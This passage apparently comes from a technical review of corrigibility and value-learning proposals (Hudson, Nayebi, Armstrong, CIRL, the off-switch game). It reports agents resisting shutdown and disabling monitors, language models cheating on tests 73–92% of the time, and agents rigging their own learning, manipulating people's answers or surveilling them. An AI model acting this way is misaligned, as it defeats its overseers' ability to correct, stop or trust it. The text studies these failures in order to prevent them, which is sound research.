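Whether people will reliably tell the agent to shut down depends on what Carey and Everitt call vigilance. Vigilant people ask the agent to shut down whenever their information leads them to expect to be worse off if it continues. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent benefits people on average if it obeys them, ensures that they are vigilant, and can always be shut down without harm. They prove a weaker result for indifferent agents, and only by assuming that the agent's behaviour leaves people vigilant. Benefit here requires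 only that people do no worse than zero on average, and the household robot meets that standard even if it never asks what they want.

People can't say what they want done if they don't know a decision has come up. Suppose the robot finds a box of old letters in a pile it is about to throw out. The household would certainly have a view, but only the robot knows the letters are in the pile. The household could be fully vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense and still say nothing, because the definition counts only the information people have. An agent that handles work nobody else follows closely will meet many such cases.

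Telling the agent also fails when it works faster than people can correct it. If the household checks on the robot every evening, the household loses 2 on average because the robot did not ask first. If a software agent did a hundred jobs of the same kind before anyone checked, the loss would be 200. Carey and Everitt accept that the constant supervision their main guarantee requires may be impractical.

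### Goals built to accept updates

Some newer proposals build the acceptance of changes into the goal itself. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives a recipe for converting almost any goal into one that accepts updates, meaning changes of goal that people send through an approved channel. In a version revised in August 2026, it works as follows:

1. The designers let the agent refuse any update at no cost. It then has nothing to gain by spending effort on preventing one.
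2. For each action, the agent predicts the reward its original goal would bring if it took that action and refused updates. It receives this prediction as its reward when it chooses the action, and it gives no weight to later rewards.
3. It receives a small fixed bonus, $\delta$, if it chooses to accept updates.

The household robot scores 5 for tidying while refusing updates and $5+\delta$ for tidying while accepting them, so it accepts them. It gets the bonus whether or not the household says anything, so it has no reason to cause an update. If asking lowers the predicted reward by 0.1, the robot scores $4.9+\delta$ for asking and $5+\delta$ for tidying without asking, so, like the compensated robot, it does not ask.

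Hudson relies on the original goal to give the agent a reason to keep people informed. So whether the robot asks what the household wants depends on how its designers classify the answer. If the original goal treats the answer as evidence about what the household wants, the prediction includes the benefit of hearing it, and the robot asks. If the answer counts as an update to that goal, the prediction assumes that the robot refuses it, so the answer has no value to the robot.

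Rewarding the agent for each update would give it a reason to seek updates. Hudson tried this in a simulated orchard, where agents earned a reward of 1 for every fruit they picked, ripe or unripe. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made the agent pick only ripe fruit from then on. Agents trained in the standard way accepted about 5% of these updates, those that earned a large reward for each update accepted 96%, and those with converted goals accepted 98%. But the agents rewarded for updates often passed up a ripe fruit beside them to pursue a supervised one and get updated.

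In a second simulation, the agents had to cross a square that triggered a shutdown request 90% of the time. Those with converted goals accepted shutdown in 89% of runs in one layout and 92% in another, about as often as it was requested. Agents trained by any of the other methods accepted it in fewer than 10% of runs.

Hudson also gave the idea to three language models as an instruction in the prompt. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With the converted goal, this fell to 1%, but they still cheated 92% of the time. The conversion leaves the original goal in place, and the goal of passing the tests gave the models no reason to ask whether anyone wanted them to cheat.

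Hudson's approach only partly protects the channel for updates. Hudson notes that nothing discourages an agent from blocking updates when it loses nothing by doing so, and advises designers to make sure that disrupting the channel always leaves the agent worse off. An agent might also block updates as a side effect, like the agent that dismantles its off button for raw materials. To discourage the agent from building helpers that do not accept updates, Hudson adds a penalty large enough to outweigh any gain from building one. This works only if the designers can list the actions that create such helpers, and Hudson does not offer a complete definition.

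*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) directly protects people's ability to correct the agent by giving it five separate reward functions: waiting for a person's approval before acting, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights decrease in that order, by enough that no gain on the task can make up for a breach of any of the others. Every helper the agent creates gets the same five functions.

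This agent does have a reason to consult people, but it has little to do with learning what they want. The agent gets the same reward for waiting however certain it is of the answer, so it would ask permission to tidy even if it knew that the household wanted tidying. It also doesn't ask which job the household prefers, because in Nayebi's basic model the agent proposes an action and the person either lets it go ahead or turns it off. If the household robot proposes tidying, half the time the household agrees and gets 10, and half the time it turns the robot off and gets nothing. The average is 5, the same as when the robot tidies without asking.

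Nayebi's reward for keeping the switch working penalises any change, up or down, in the probability that the switch works. A robot that broke the switch to save time would lose more than it could gain from the task, which is a clear improvement on indifference. But the reward also penalises a robot for repairing a switch that somebody else has broken, and Soares and colleagues would want the robot to make that repair.

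The reward for truthfulness does not make the agent volunteer information either. An agent that says nothing still earns it, because the reward requires only that everything the agent says is true. The robot that found the old letters would be penalised for throwing them out if that counted as an irreversible effect, but it would earn nothing extra by telling the household about them. Nayebi's proof that the agent benefits people, like Carey and Everitt's, assumes that people are vigilant enough to turn it off when it is about to do harm.

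## Making the learning process unbiased or counterfactual

Compensation terms leave an agent's learning process unchanged and adjust its reward afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues instead looked for conditions on the learning process itself, $P(R\mid h)$, that would stop an agent from steering what it learns. An agent whose learning process meets these conditions keeps the full reward for acting on an answer, so it can still have a reason to ask.

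### Keeping the average fixed

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if no policy can shift its conclusions on average. (Earlier texts say "unbiased".) To state this exactly, they average the candidate reward functions that remain after a complete history $h_n$:

$$e(h_n)=\sum_R P(R\mid h_n)\,R.$$

For the household robot, $e(h_n)$ is the tidying function after the answer "tidy", the cooking function after the answer "cook", and an even mixture of the two if it hears nothing. The process is unriggable if, for every partial history $h_m$, the sum

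$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi)\,e(h_n)$$

has the same value for every policy $\pi$.

Asking an honest question passes this test. The robot hears "tidy" half the time and "cook" half the time, so on average it ends up with the same even mixture it would have kept by not asking. Forcing the answer "tidy" fails the test because it produces the tidying function every time.

Under this condition, the agent also gains nothing by avoiding a question. An early version, in *value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, requires the expected probability of each reward function to be the same after any action. If the agent in Cake or Death knows that people would say "cake", it must value cake just as much whether or not it asks.

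A riggable agent can choose an action that every candidate reward function ranks below the same alternative. A reader of *Why we want unbiased learning processes* imagined an agent designed so that asking permission is always worth 2 more than acting without it. If this agent gives somebody heroin, it sees their ecstasy and concludes that giving heroin was worth 5 and asking would have been worth 7. If it asks, the person says no, and it concludes that giving heroin would have been worth −1 and asking was worth 1. Asking is worth more under either conclusion, but the agent compares the 5 it would get from giving heroin with the 1 it would get from asking, and gives the heroin. Designers therefore can't make a riggable agent ask just by ranking asking above acting.

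Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learner never chooses a policy if another policy is certain to score higher by every reward function the learner might end up with. They also prove that, for any riggable process, one can swap in reward functions that lead the agent to make such a choice, while leaving the structure of the learning unchanged.

Their paper includes a recipe for making any process unriggable. Designers pick a default policy. After each action, they take the average conclusion under the default, subtract the average conclusion that the action leads to, and add the result to the agent's reward function. If $T$ is the tidying function, $C$ is the cooking function, and the default is an honest question, the average conclusion under the default is $\tfrac12T+\tfrac12C$. Forcing the answer "tidy" leads to $T$, so the recipe adds $\tfrac12C-\tfrac12T$, which brings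 the robot's reward function back to $\tfrac12T+\tfrac12C$. The robot now expects 5 from forcing the answer and 7 from asking, so it asks. The recipe can produce strange goals, though. In one of the paper's examples, the agent ends up with one and a half times one reward function minus half of another, which rewards it for doing badly by the second function.

### A coin toss in place of an answer

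Suppose the household wants the same job done on two days, but nobody can answer the robot until tomorrow. The robot can tidy today, ask tomorrow and expect 5 + 7 = 12. Suppose also that its learning process lets a coin toss determine the right goal, with heads for tidying and tails for cooking. The coin picks each goal half the time, just as the household would, so the process is still unriggable. If the robot tosses the coin today, it will be sure of its goal on both days and expect 7 + 7 = 14.

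| What the robot does | What the robot expects | What the household gets on average |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin today and obeys it | 14 | 7 |
| Tidies today, asks tomorrow | 12 | 12 |
| Tidies on both days without learning anything | 10 | 10 |

The household gets 7 because the coin flip is unrelated to what the household wants. Half the time the flip makes the robot tidy, which brings the household 5 a day on average, and half the time it makes the robot cook, which brings 2. The average is 3.5 a day, less than the household would get from a robot that never learned anything.

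*Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes this as a kind of artificial learning that agents turn to when real learning is slow or incomplete. Expected reward is a convex function of the agent's probability, so a coin toss that moves the probability towards either end of the curve raises expected reward just as a true answer does. Unriggability constrains only the average of that probability, so a coin toss is worth as much to this robot as a perfect answer. If asking lowered its reward by even 0.1 and tossing a coin did not, it would prefer the coin even when the household was there to ask.

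Forbidding coins would not be enough, because the robot can force people to answer at random. A discussion of *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* mentions an AI that does this. (CIRL is a design in which an agent learns a person's goal by working with them.) The average is still right, but the person's answer is worthless as evidence.

The robot doesn't need to use force either. In an example from *reward function learning the learning process*, a robot can ask either an adult or an infant which job to do, and the infant answers at random. The robot adopts the first answer it hears and considers both answers equally likely from either person. The infant is one square closer, so the robot asks the infant.

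### Goals that do not fit the situation

Even with an unriggable process, an agent may be able to choose which goal goes with which circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its reward function gives 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns 1 for a black win when it plays white and for a white win when it plays black. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap. If it would have won half its games by trying, its expected reward rises from 0.5 to nearly 1.

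The same gap can make an agent avoid information. In *value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, an agent has one attempt at either baking a cake or causing a death. One task is easy and always succeeds, and the other is hard and succeeds 10% of the time. The agent does not know which task is easy or which is right, so it expects 0.275 from attempting either. It then overhears somebody it trusts say that the right task is the hard one. Cake and death remain equally likely to be right, but the agent can no longer expect more than 0.1, whatever else it learns. If its learning process takes the remark into account only after the agent hears it, the agent would rather avoid or silence the speaker. Doing so breaks no rule, because each goal has a probability of one half either way. The post suggests a stricter rule that would also fix the probability of every combination of a goal and an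 outside fact, such as "cake is right and cake is hard".

New information can also turn an unriggable process into a riggable one. Suppose the robot overhears a remark that makes it 80% sure the household wants cooking. If it asks, it will probably hear "cook", whereas the coin still has even odds. For one day's work, the robot now expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 from asking and 7 from the coin, so it has a motive to toss the coin to avoid hearing "cook". The process was unriggable before only because the robot's beliefs happened to give the household's answer and the coin the same odds.

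### Learning a fact the agent cannot change

Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. Let $\mu$ stand for an environment, a full account of how the world would respond to anything the agent did. The agent does not know which environment it is in, but its actions cannot change that. A learning process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule $\eta$ assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, so that for every complete history

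$$P(R\mid h_n)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n).$$

The history appears only in $P(\mu\mid h_n)$, the probability the agent assigns to each environment $\mu$ given what it has observed. If the robot can force the answer "tidy" whatever the household wants, it learns nothing from a forced "tidy" about which environment it is in, so the probability stays at one half, as it would after a coin toss.

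Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. By Bayes' rule, whatever an agent plans to do, the probability it expects to give to an environment later equals the probability it gives it now, so its average conclusion about the reward function must stay the same too. A reader commenting on a post by Armstrong compared unriggability to a medical treatment that has no effect on average, though it might help half the patients and harm the other half, and uninfluenceability to a treatment that has no effect on any patient.

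Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process on a larger set of environments that reaches the same conclusions on average. The agent sees the same things with the same probabilities in the larger set, and an optimal agent would act the same way under both processes.

That equivalence does little to help the household. In the environments constructed for the coin example, the right job would be settled beforehand and the coin would reveal it, so the robot would be right to toss the coin. In the real environment, the robot's rule $\eta$ uses the wrong fact, and only designers who know how the coin relates to the household's wishes can notice this.

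*reward function learning the learning process* warns that an uninfluenceable process can still be a bad one. Examples include a process that never learns anything, "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite", and "do what the infant says". The condition stops the agent from steering the learning process, but doesn't ensure that the fact it is learning about is worth learning. The post adds that almost any process involving human feedback is riggable to some degree, because the agent's actions affect the feedback, and that designers might accept a little rigging in exchange for other benefits.

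### Pursuing what people would have said

Some designs treat people's wishes themselves as the fixed fact. Armstrong and colleagues instead ask what the learning process would have concluded if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. This approach works for any learning process.

They explain the idea with an envelope. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent cannot change the past, so its learning process is uninfluenceable. If people instead tell it to maximise whatever somebody will write there in an hour, it can write its own instructions. If people tell it to maximise what somebody would have written there in an hour had the agent never been turned on, it again gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because its own note is not evidence of what a person would have written.

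In symbols, write $\pi_0$ for the default policy. The counterfactual learner's rule is

$$P(R\mid\eta,\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n).$$

For each environment it might be in, the agent works out which histories the default policy would have produced and which reward functions the original learning process would have assigned to them. It weights those reward functions by how likely it thinks each environment is, and updates the weights as it sees more.

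Suppose the robot's default is to ask an honest question tomorrow morning. Its goal is then whatever the household would answer. The robot gains nothing from forcing the household to say "tidy" today or from flipping a coin, and expects 10 over the two days either way. If it tidies today and asks tomorrow, it expects 12. If it finds a note on the fridge today in the household's handwriting, it can use the note as evidence and expect 14. The robot can learn what the default policy would have revealed without following that policy.

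Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the same method to the robot that gives out wristbands at a concert hall and later sells drinks. Their default policy is to check everybody's identification. The robot earns 1 for selling a drink if the customer would have had a wristband under that policy, and −1 if not, so its reward depends on the customer's real age and it gains nothing by giving out extra wristbands. Asking for identification lowers its reward by 1, so the robot still judges age by appearance, but it has some reason to ask. A customer who looks old enough has a two-thirds chance of being so, which makes serving them worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If the robot knew their age, it could expect 2/3. The robot would therefore ask if asking lowered its reward by less than 1/3. With a compensation term, the limit was 1/300.

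The robot would get −1 per customer if it followed the default policy, but this does no harm because the robot uses the policy only as a reference point.

### The child and the two parents

Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual repair in their career simulation. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every turn subtracts 0.1. The father stands one step left of the starting square and the mother two steps right. A run ends when the child reaches the money or the stethoscope, or walks into a wall.

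For each set-up, they trained a standard agent and a counterfactual one 1,000 times and averaged the results. The standard agent takes its goal from the first parent it visits, as before. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to take three steps to the right, which leads it to the mother and then into the wall, so its goal is whatever the mother would say. The researchers treated her answer as correct when scoring both agents.

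| What the agent believes beforehand | Standard agent | What it expects | What it earns by the mother's word | Counterfactual agent | What it expects and earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
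| Either parent may say either, independently | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys her | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, but the agent does not know on what | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 |

In the top two rows, the standard agent makes a needless visit or refuses to ask because its learning process is riggable. The counterfactual agent already knows what the mother will say and acts on it straight away.

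When each parent might say anything, the standard agent's process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable. The agent asks the father because he is closer, although his answer gives no information about the mother's. Judged by the mother's answer, the agent earns −0.3 when the parents disagree, which happens half the time, and 2.45 on average. As in the coin example, it would have done better not to ask, since taking the money without asking anybody would have earned 4.9 on average, twice as much.

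The counterfactual agent goes to the mother, but only by a margin of 0.1. Without her answer, it would take the money and expect a total reward of 4.9. Her answer adds 0.5 to its expected reward, because half the time it can fetch the stethoscope for a reward of 1 instead of picking up worthless money. The longer walk subtracts 0.4. If she stood one step further away, the walk would subtract 0.6 and the agent would take the money without asking.

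When the parents are sure to agree, the counterfactual agent asks the father, because he is closer and his answer is perfect evidence of the mother's.

The gap between 2.45 and 5.0 depends entirely on the researchers' decision to make the mother the authority. If the default policy had led to the father, the standard agent would have asked the right parent and earned 5.2. The experiment shows that a counterfactual learner reliably pursues the goal its default policy determines, but it cannot show whether a designer chose the right default.

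### What the default leaves to learn

The most obvious default is for the agent to do nothing. The robot's goal would then be whatever it would have learned by standing idle. If the household would never have told an idle robot anything, that goal would be an even mixture of tidying and cooking. The robot already knows this, so it would learn nothing about its goal from an answer. It tidies on both days and the household gets 10, as it would from a robot with compensation terms.

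Suppose there was a 30% chance that the household would have spoken to an idle robot. If the robot asks and hears "cook", the probability that its goal is cooking rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × ½ = 65%. The 35% probability of tidying is still above 2/7, the level below which it would switch to cooking, so the robot tidies anyway and gains nothing by asking. The answer is valuable only if the robot can also find out whether the household would have spoken, in which case it is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 a day.

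*Stratified learning and action* proposes a default agent that follows an "obsessive learning policy", spending all its time working out what people value instead of doing nothing. The real agent would act on the values the default agent would have arrived at. For the household robot, the default could be to ask an honest question every morning and do no other work. There is then always an answer to find, it is worth 2 a day, and the robot has a reason to look for it as early as possible.

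The default policy may ask questions badly. For example, it might badger the household until someone said "tidy" just to end the conversation. The real robot would never badger or manipulate anyone, but it would take the answer that badgering would have produced as its goal, expect 10 a day from tidying, and have no reason to ask. The household would get 5 a day, the same as from a robot that forces the answer. Designers therefore need to trust how the default policy asks questions, even though nobody will ever run it.

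### Wanting the answer but not the means of giving it

A counterfactual agent's interest in the answer does not extend to the arrangements by which people set its goal. Armstrong (2017), in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, described an early design of this type, which he called stratified. Suppose that people will choose between two reward functions, $u$ and $v$, and write $\varnothing$ for the default action. The agent scores an action $a$ by

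$$P(u\mid\varnothing)\,E_{\varnothing,u}(u\mid a)+P(v\mid\varnothing)\,E_{\varnothing,v}(v\mid a).$$

Here $P(u\mid\varnothing)$ is the probability that people would have chosen $u$ if the agent had taken the default action, and $E_{\varnothing,u}(u\mid a)$ is the expected reward of $a$, as measured by $u$, in the worlds where they would have chosen $u$. The agent thus scores each possible world by what people would have chosen there, even if its own action leads them to choose something else.

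Armstrong developed this to stop a trick that some compensated agents can use. For example, an AI might have a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If it wins, it can use the money to bring the chosen reward function up to 1. If it loses, $u$ yields 0 and $v$ yields 0.5. People are equally likely to choose either function. The AI arranges for them to choose $u$ only when the ticket wins, and always when it does, so $u$ yields 1 whenever they choose it. If the AI's compensation then raises the value of $v$ to 1 as well, it expects 1 whichever function they choose, although its chance of winning has not changed. This is similar to what the agent did when it built an arm to press its own shutdown button whenever a coin landed tails.

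The stratified AI does not gain from this. If it leaves people alone, it expects 0.1 in the worlds where they would have chosen $u$ and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 in the worlds where they would have chosen $v$, an average of 0.325. With the trick, the AI spends the winnings on $u$ in some of the worlds where they would have chosen $v$, so the 0.55 falls to 0.5 and the average to 0.3.

Armstrong notes that such an agent wants to learn what people would have chosen, but has "no particular desire to keep the mechanism" that lets them choose. Suppose the household gives its instructions over an intercom, and the battery runs flat before the robot hears the answer. The robot will replace the battery if that is the easiest way to find out, but will leave it flat if it can get the answer from the shopping list. A robot with compensation terms would not look for the answer in either place.

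The design is also unstable over time. Today the agent cares about what people would have chosen, but its later goal depends on what they actually choose. If it expects the two to differ, it has a reason to restrict what its later self can do.

### Corrections nobody would have made

A commenter on Armstrong's post asked how the stratified agent would respond to a shutdown order. People seldom shut down an AI that does nothing, so with inaction as the default, the probability that they would have chosen shutdown is close to zero, and the agent has almost no reason to shut down when ordered to. The commenter then supposed that impatient people would shut down even an idle AI and patient people would not. The AI would try to work out whether its owners were patient, and would treat their real order only as evidence about their patience. The commenter concluded that it would sometimes ignore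 the order, and Armstrong agreed.

This matters because people often give an order in response to something the agent has done. Suppose a robot is about to throw out a box of old letters and somebody shouts "stop". Nobody would have shouted if the robot had been standing in a corner. The default therefore leaves out the corrections that the agent's own mistakes provoke.

A default that only asks questions has a similar defect. Suppose the household asks for tidying on the first day and the robot tidies. On the second morning the house is clean, so the household says "cook". But the default robot would have done no work, so the house would still be dirty and the household would have said "tidy" again. The counterfactual robot acts on that hypothetical answer and tidies a clean house. The household gets 10 over the two days instead of the 14 it would have had from a robot that obeyed its actual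 requests.

Designers could choose a default that asks every morning and follows the answer. It need not be fast or clever, as long as they trust it, and the real robot could pursue the same answers more efficiently. But as the real robot did more and better work, the real household's history would drift away from the imaginary one, and the real answers would become poorer evidence of the imaginary ones. At even odds, the robot would stop asking once the two sets of answers matched less than 5/7 of the time.

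The problem grows when the agent can change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of scoring an AI in such cases. One uses the wishes people would have had if the AI had always done nothing. In one of the paper's examples, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would at first value this at −100, but afterwards he would value each further dose of conspiracy material at 100. An AI scored by Bob's wishes at each moment converts him if it has more than two steps, while an AI scored by the wishes he would have had if it had done nothing leaves him alone.

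In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would never become one unaided. His AI assistant could push him into it, but he would then be miserable. Without the assistant he would have kept longing to be a poet, so an assistant scored by that wish pushes him into it and keeps him writing, even when he wants to stop. Carroll and colleagues add that scoring this way means giving up on helping people improve their wishes beyond what would have happened anyway. If the robot told the household something true and useful that changed its mind, the robot would still have to serve the household's uninformed wish.

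The reference point can also be used to set a limit instead of a goal. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring how far people's preferences under an AI system have moved from where they would have been under a baseline policy, and allowing only systems that keep this distance within bounds. Its formulation leaves room for people to change their minds and for the system to respond. Someone still has to choose the baseline, and according to the paper, the right one depends on people's culture and stage of development.

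Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make one uninfluenceable, designers must therefore decide a great deal in advance, even what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the counterfactual method doesn't work where people need actual control over the agent, and they offer another method for those cases. At the concert hall, the robot's reward for drinks would depend only on customers whose identification the human staff had checked, and the robot cannot influence those checks. The staff's real checks then determine what the robot does, and it has no reason to give out extra wristbands.

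But this robot loses most of its reason to ask. The staff correct any wrong wristband they find, so for the only customers who count, the robot will learn what it needs without asking. It would check identification itself only if doing so lowered its reward by less than 1/300, the same limit as for the robot with compensation terms.

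## Making human wishes a fixed fact to be discovered

A counterfactual learner takes its goal from an imaginary conversation, so designers have to trust the default policy that would have conducted it. A fact-based learner is a value learner that takes a more direct approach, treating people's wishes as a fixed but hidden fact and their answers as evidence of it. The household wants either tidying or cooking before the robot does anything, and the robot's actions cannot change which. The learning process is therefore uninfluenceable.

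### Answers as evidence

Designers give a fact-based learner a prior and an answer model. The prior is the probability of each reward function before the agent has heard anything. The answer model gives the probability of each answer, depending on which reward function is right and on how the agent obtained the answer. If action $a$ brings answer $y$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$P(R\mid y,a)=\frac{P(R)\,P(y\mid R,a)}{\sum_{R'}P(R')\,P(y\mid R',a)}.$$

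The action $a$ distinguishes asking from forcing an answer. When the robot hears "tidy", it considers how likely it was to hear that if the household wanted cooking. If it honestly asked a household that knows what it wants, the probability is zero, so the robot becomes certain that the household wants tidying. If it forced the answer, the probability is one, the same as if the household wanted tidying, so the robot's belief stays at one half.

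| What the robot does | Chance of "tidy" if tidying is wanted | Chance of "tidy" if cooking is wanted | What the robot expects | What the answer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks an honest question | 100% | 0% | 7 | 2 |
| Asks a leading question | 100% | 60% | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Forces the answer "tidy" | 100% | 100% | 5 | 0 |

In the middle row, the robot asks "You'd like me to tidy, wouldn't you?", and 60% of the people who want cooking agree. The more people give in, the less the robot learns, so it has its own reason to ask neutrally. If forcing the answer lowered its reward even slightly, it would do better to tidy without asking. The robot also gains nothing from an answer decided by a coin toss, and it still benefits from asking early.

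Everitt and Hutter prove in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018) that an agent has no direct incentive to corrupt the answers it learns from if its beliefs about the world and about the right reward function form a single Bayesian model. They have since replaced this report with a newer paper.

### Learning as a game for two

The best-known formal version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, which later papers often call an assistance game. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning works out somebody's reward function by watching what they do. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a game between a person and a robot:

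1. The game begins with a state of the world and a parameter $\theta$, which picks out the person's reward function and never changes. Both players know the probabilities of the possible starting points, but only the person sees $\theta$.
2. At each step both players see the state and choose an action, and each sees what the other did.
3. Both receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, which depends on the state, the two actions and the person's $\theta$.

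The robot tries to satisfy the person's desires, not adopt them. If it learns that somebody wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get that person coffee and does not start wanting any itself. It receives no bonus for learning, but it learns because knowing $\theta$ better lets it earn more of the shared reward, and the person teaches for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is an optimal solution in which both players' choices depend only on the current state, the person's $\theta$ and the robot's current belief about $\theta$. The robot can therefore judge the value of a question by how the answer would change that belief, just as the household robot does.

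Teaching can require a person to act in a way that would be inefficient if she were working alone. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items of stationery, and then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot would then infer that she prefers paperclips, without knowing how strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

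A robot that assumes people act as if nobody were watching can remain unsure of what they want. Suppose a household wants cooking, and the only sensible first step is to clear the kitchen table. Someone who wanted tidying would be equally likely to clear the table or sweep the floor. When the robot sees a person clear the table, the probability that they want cooking rises from one half to two thirds. The expected value of tidying is then 3.33 and that of cooking is 2.67, so the robot tidies. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this an inference ceiling. If everything a person would do for the true goal also suits another goal, the robot can't become certain by observing them, even if people never make mistakes. Someone who knew that the robot was watching would get out a saucepan first to show that they wanted cooking.

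Solving these games is hard because the robot has to plan over every belief it might come to hold. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. In their solutions, the person still teaches, and the robot interprets the person's actions as teaching.

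### Why the robot leaves its off switch alone

The same approach gives an agent a reason to accept being turned off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is $U$, which the person knows but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling its switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

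In the household example, tidying is never worse than doing nothing, so the robot would gain nothing by waiting for permission. The game matters when the planned action could do harm. Suppose the robot is about to throw out a box of old letters. This is worth 1 if the letters are junk and −9 if somebody treasures them, and the robot is 95% sure that they are junk. Throwing them out at once is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. If the robot announces its plan first, the household will stop it exactly when somebody treasures the letters, so waiting is worth 0.95, and the robot gains 0.45 by leaving the switch working.

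If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, the robot's gain from waiting is

$$\Delta=E[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{E[U],0\}.$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, when the person decides rationally, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that information never has negative value, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether $U$ is above or below zero. If the robot regards being switched off as a random event, like a lightning strike, the incentive disappears and the robot is at best indifferent, much like the agents with compensation terms.

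People also make mistakes. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident about the letters, assuming the household is equally reliable whether the letters are junk or treasure.

| How sure the robot is that the letters are junk | Gain from waiting if the household is always right | How often the household must be right for waiting to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.45 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 92% |
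| 99.9% | 0.009 | 99% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how sharply the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and $P(C)$ is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot will wait for the person's decision if it is uncertain and the person is discerning, but not if it is confident and the person is erratic. Sometimes it is right not to wait. The paper's example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a robot that first estimates the person's preferences from a message, and also concludes that a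 robot overseen by a fallible person will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve this. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerated uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

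### Paying for the truth

A fact-based learner gains nothing from a forged answer, but it values a true answer no matter how it was obtained. Suppose the robot gets the right answer every time by interrogating people relentlessly, but only 80% of the time by asking politely, because people are sometimes distracted or embarrassed. Its expected reward is 5.6 if it asks politely and 7 if it interrogates, so it would interrogate whenever doing so lowered its reward by less than 1.4. If the answer settled what to do for a hundred days, the difference would be 140. Reading private messages or hiding a microphone in the kitchen could raise its expected reward by as much.

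The simplest remedy is to include the harm of interrogation in the reward. If every reward function the robot considers includes a loss of 2 for interrogating people, the robot asks politely when it has only one day of work to do. Over a hundred days it would interrogate them anyway, because the gain grows with the amount of work while the harm happens once. That is acceptable if 2 accurately measures how much people mind, since the household is then better off by its own standards. But if designers leave the loss out or set it too low, nothing else in the fact-based learner's goal protects people from being questioned too hard.

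Asking politely more than once can replace some of the pressure. If the robot asks three times and the person's mistakes are independent, the majority answer is right 89.6% of the time. The robot then expects 6.27, which cuts the advantage of interrogation from 1.4 to 0.73. Repetition doesn't help if the person makes the same mistake every time.

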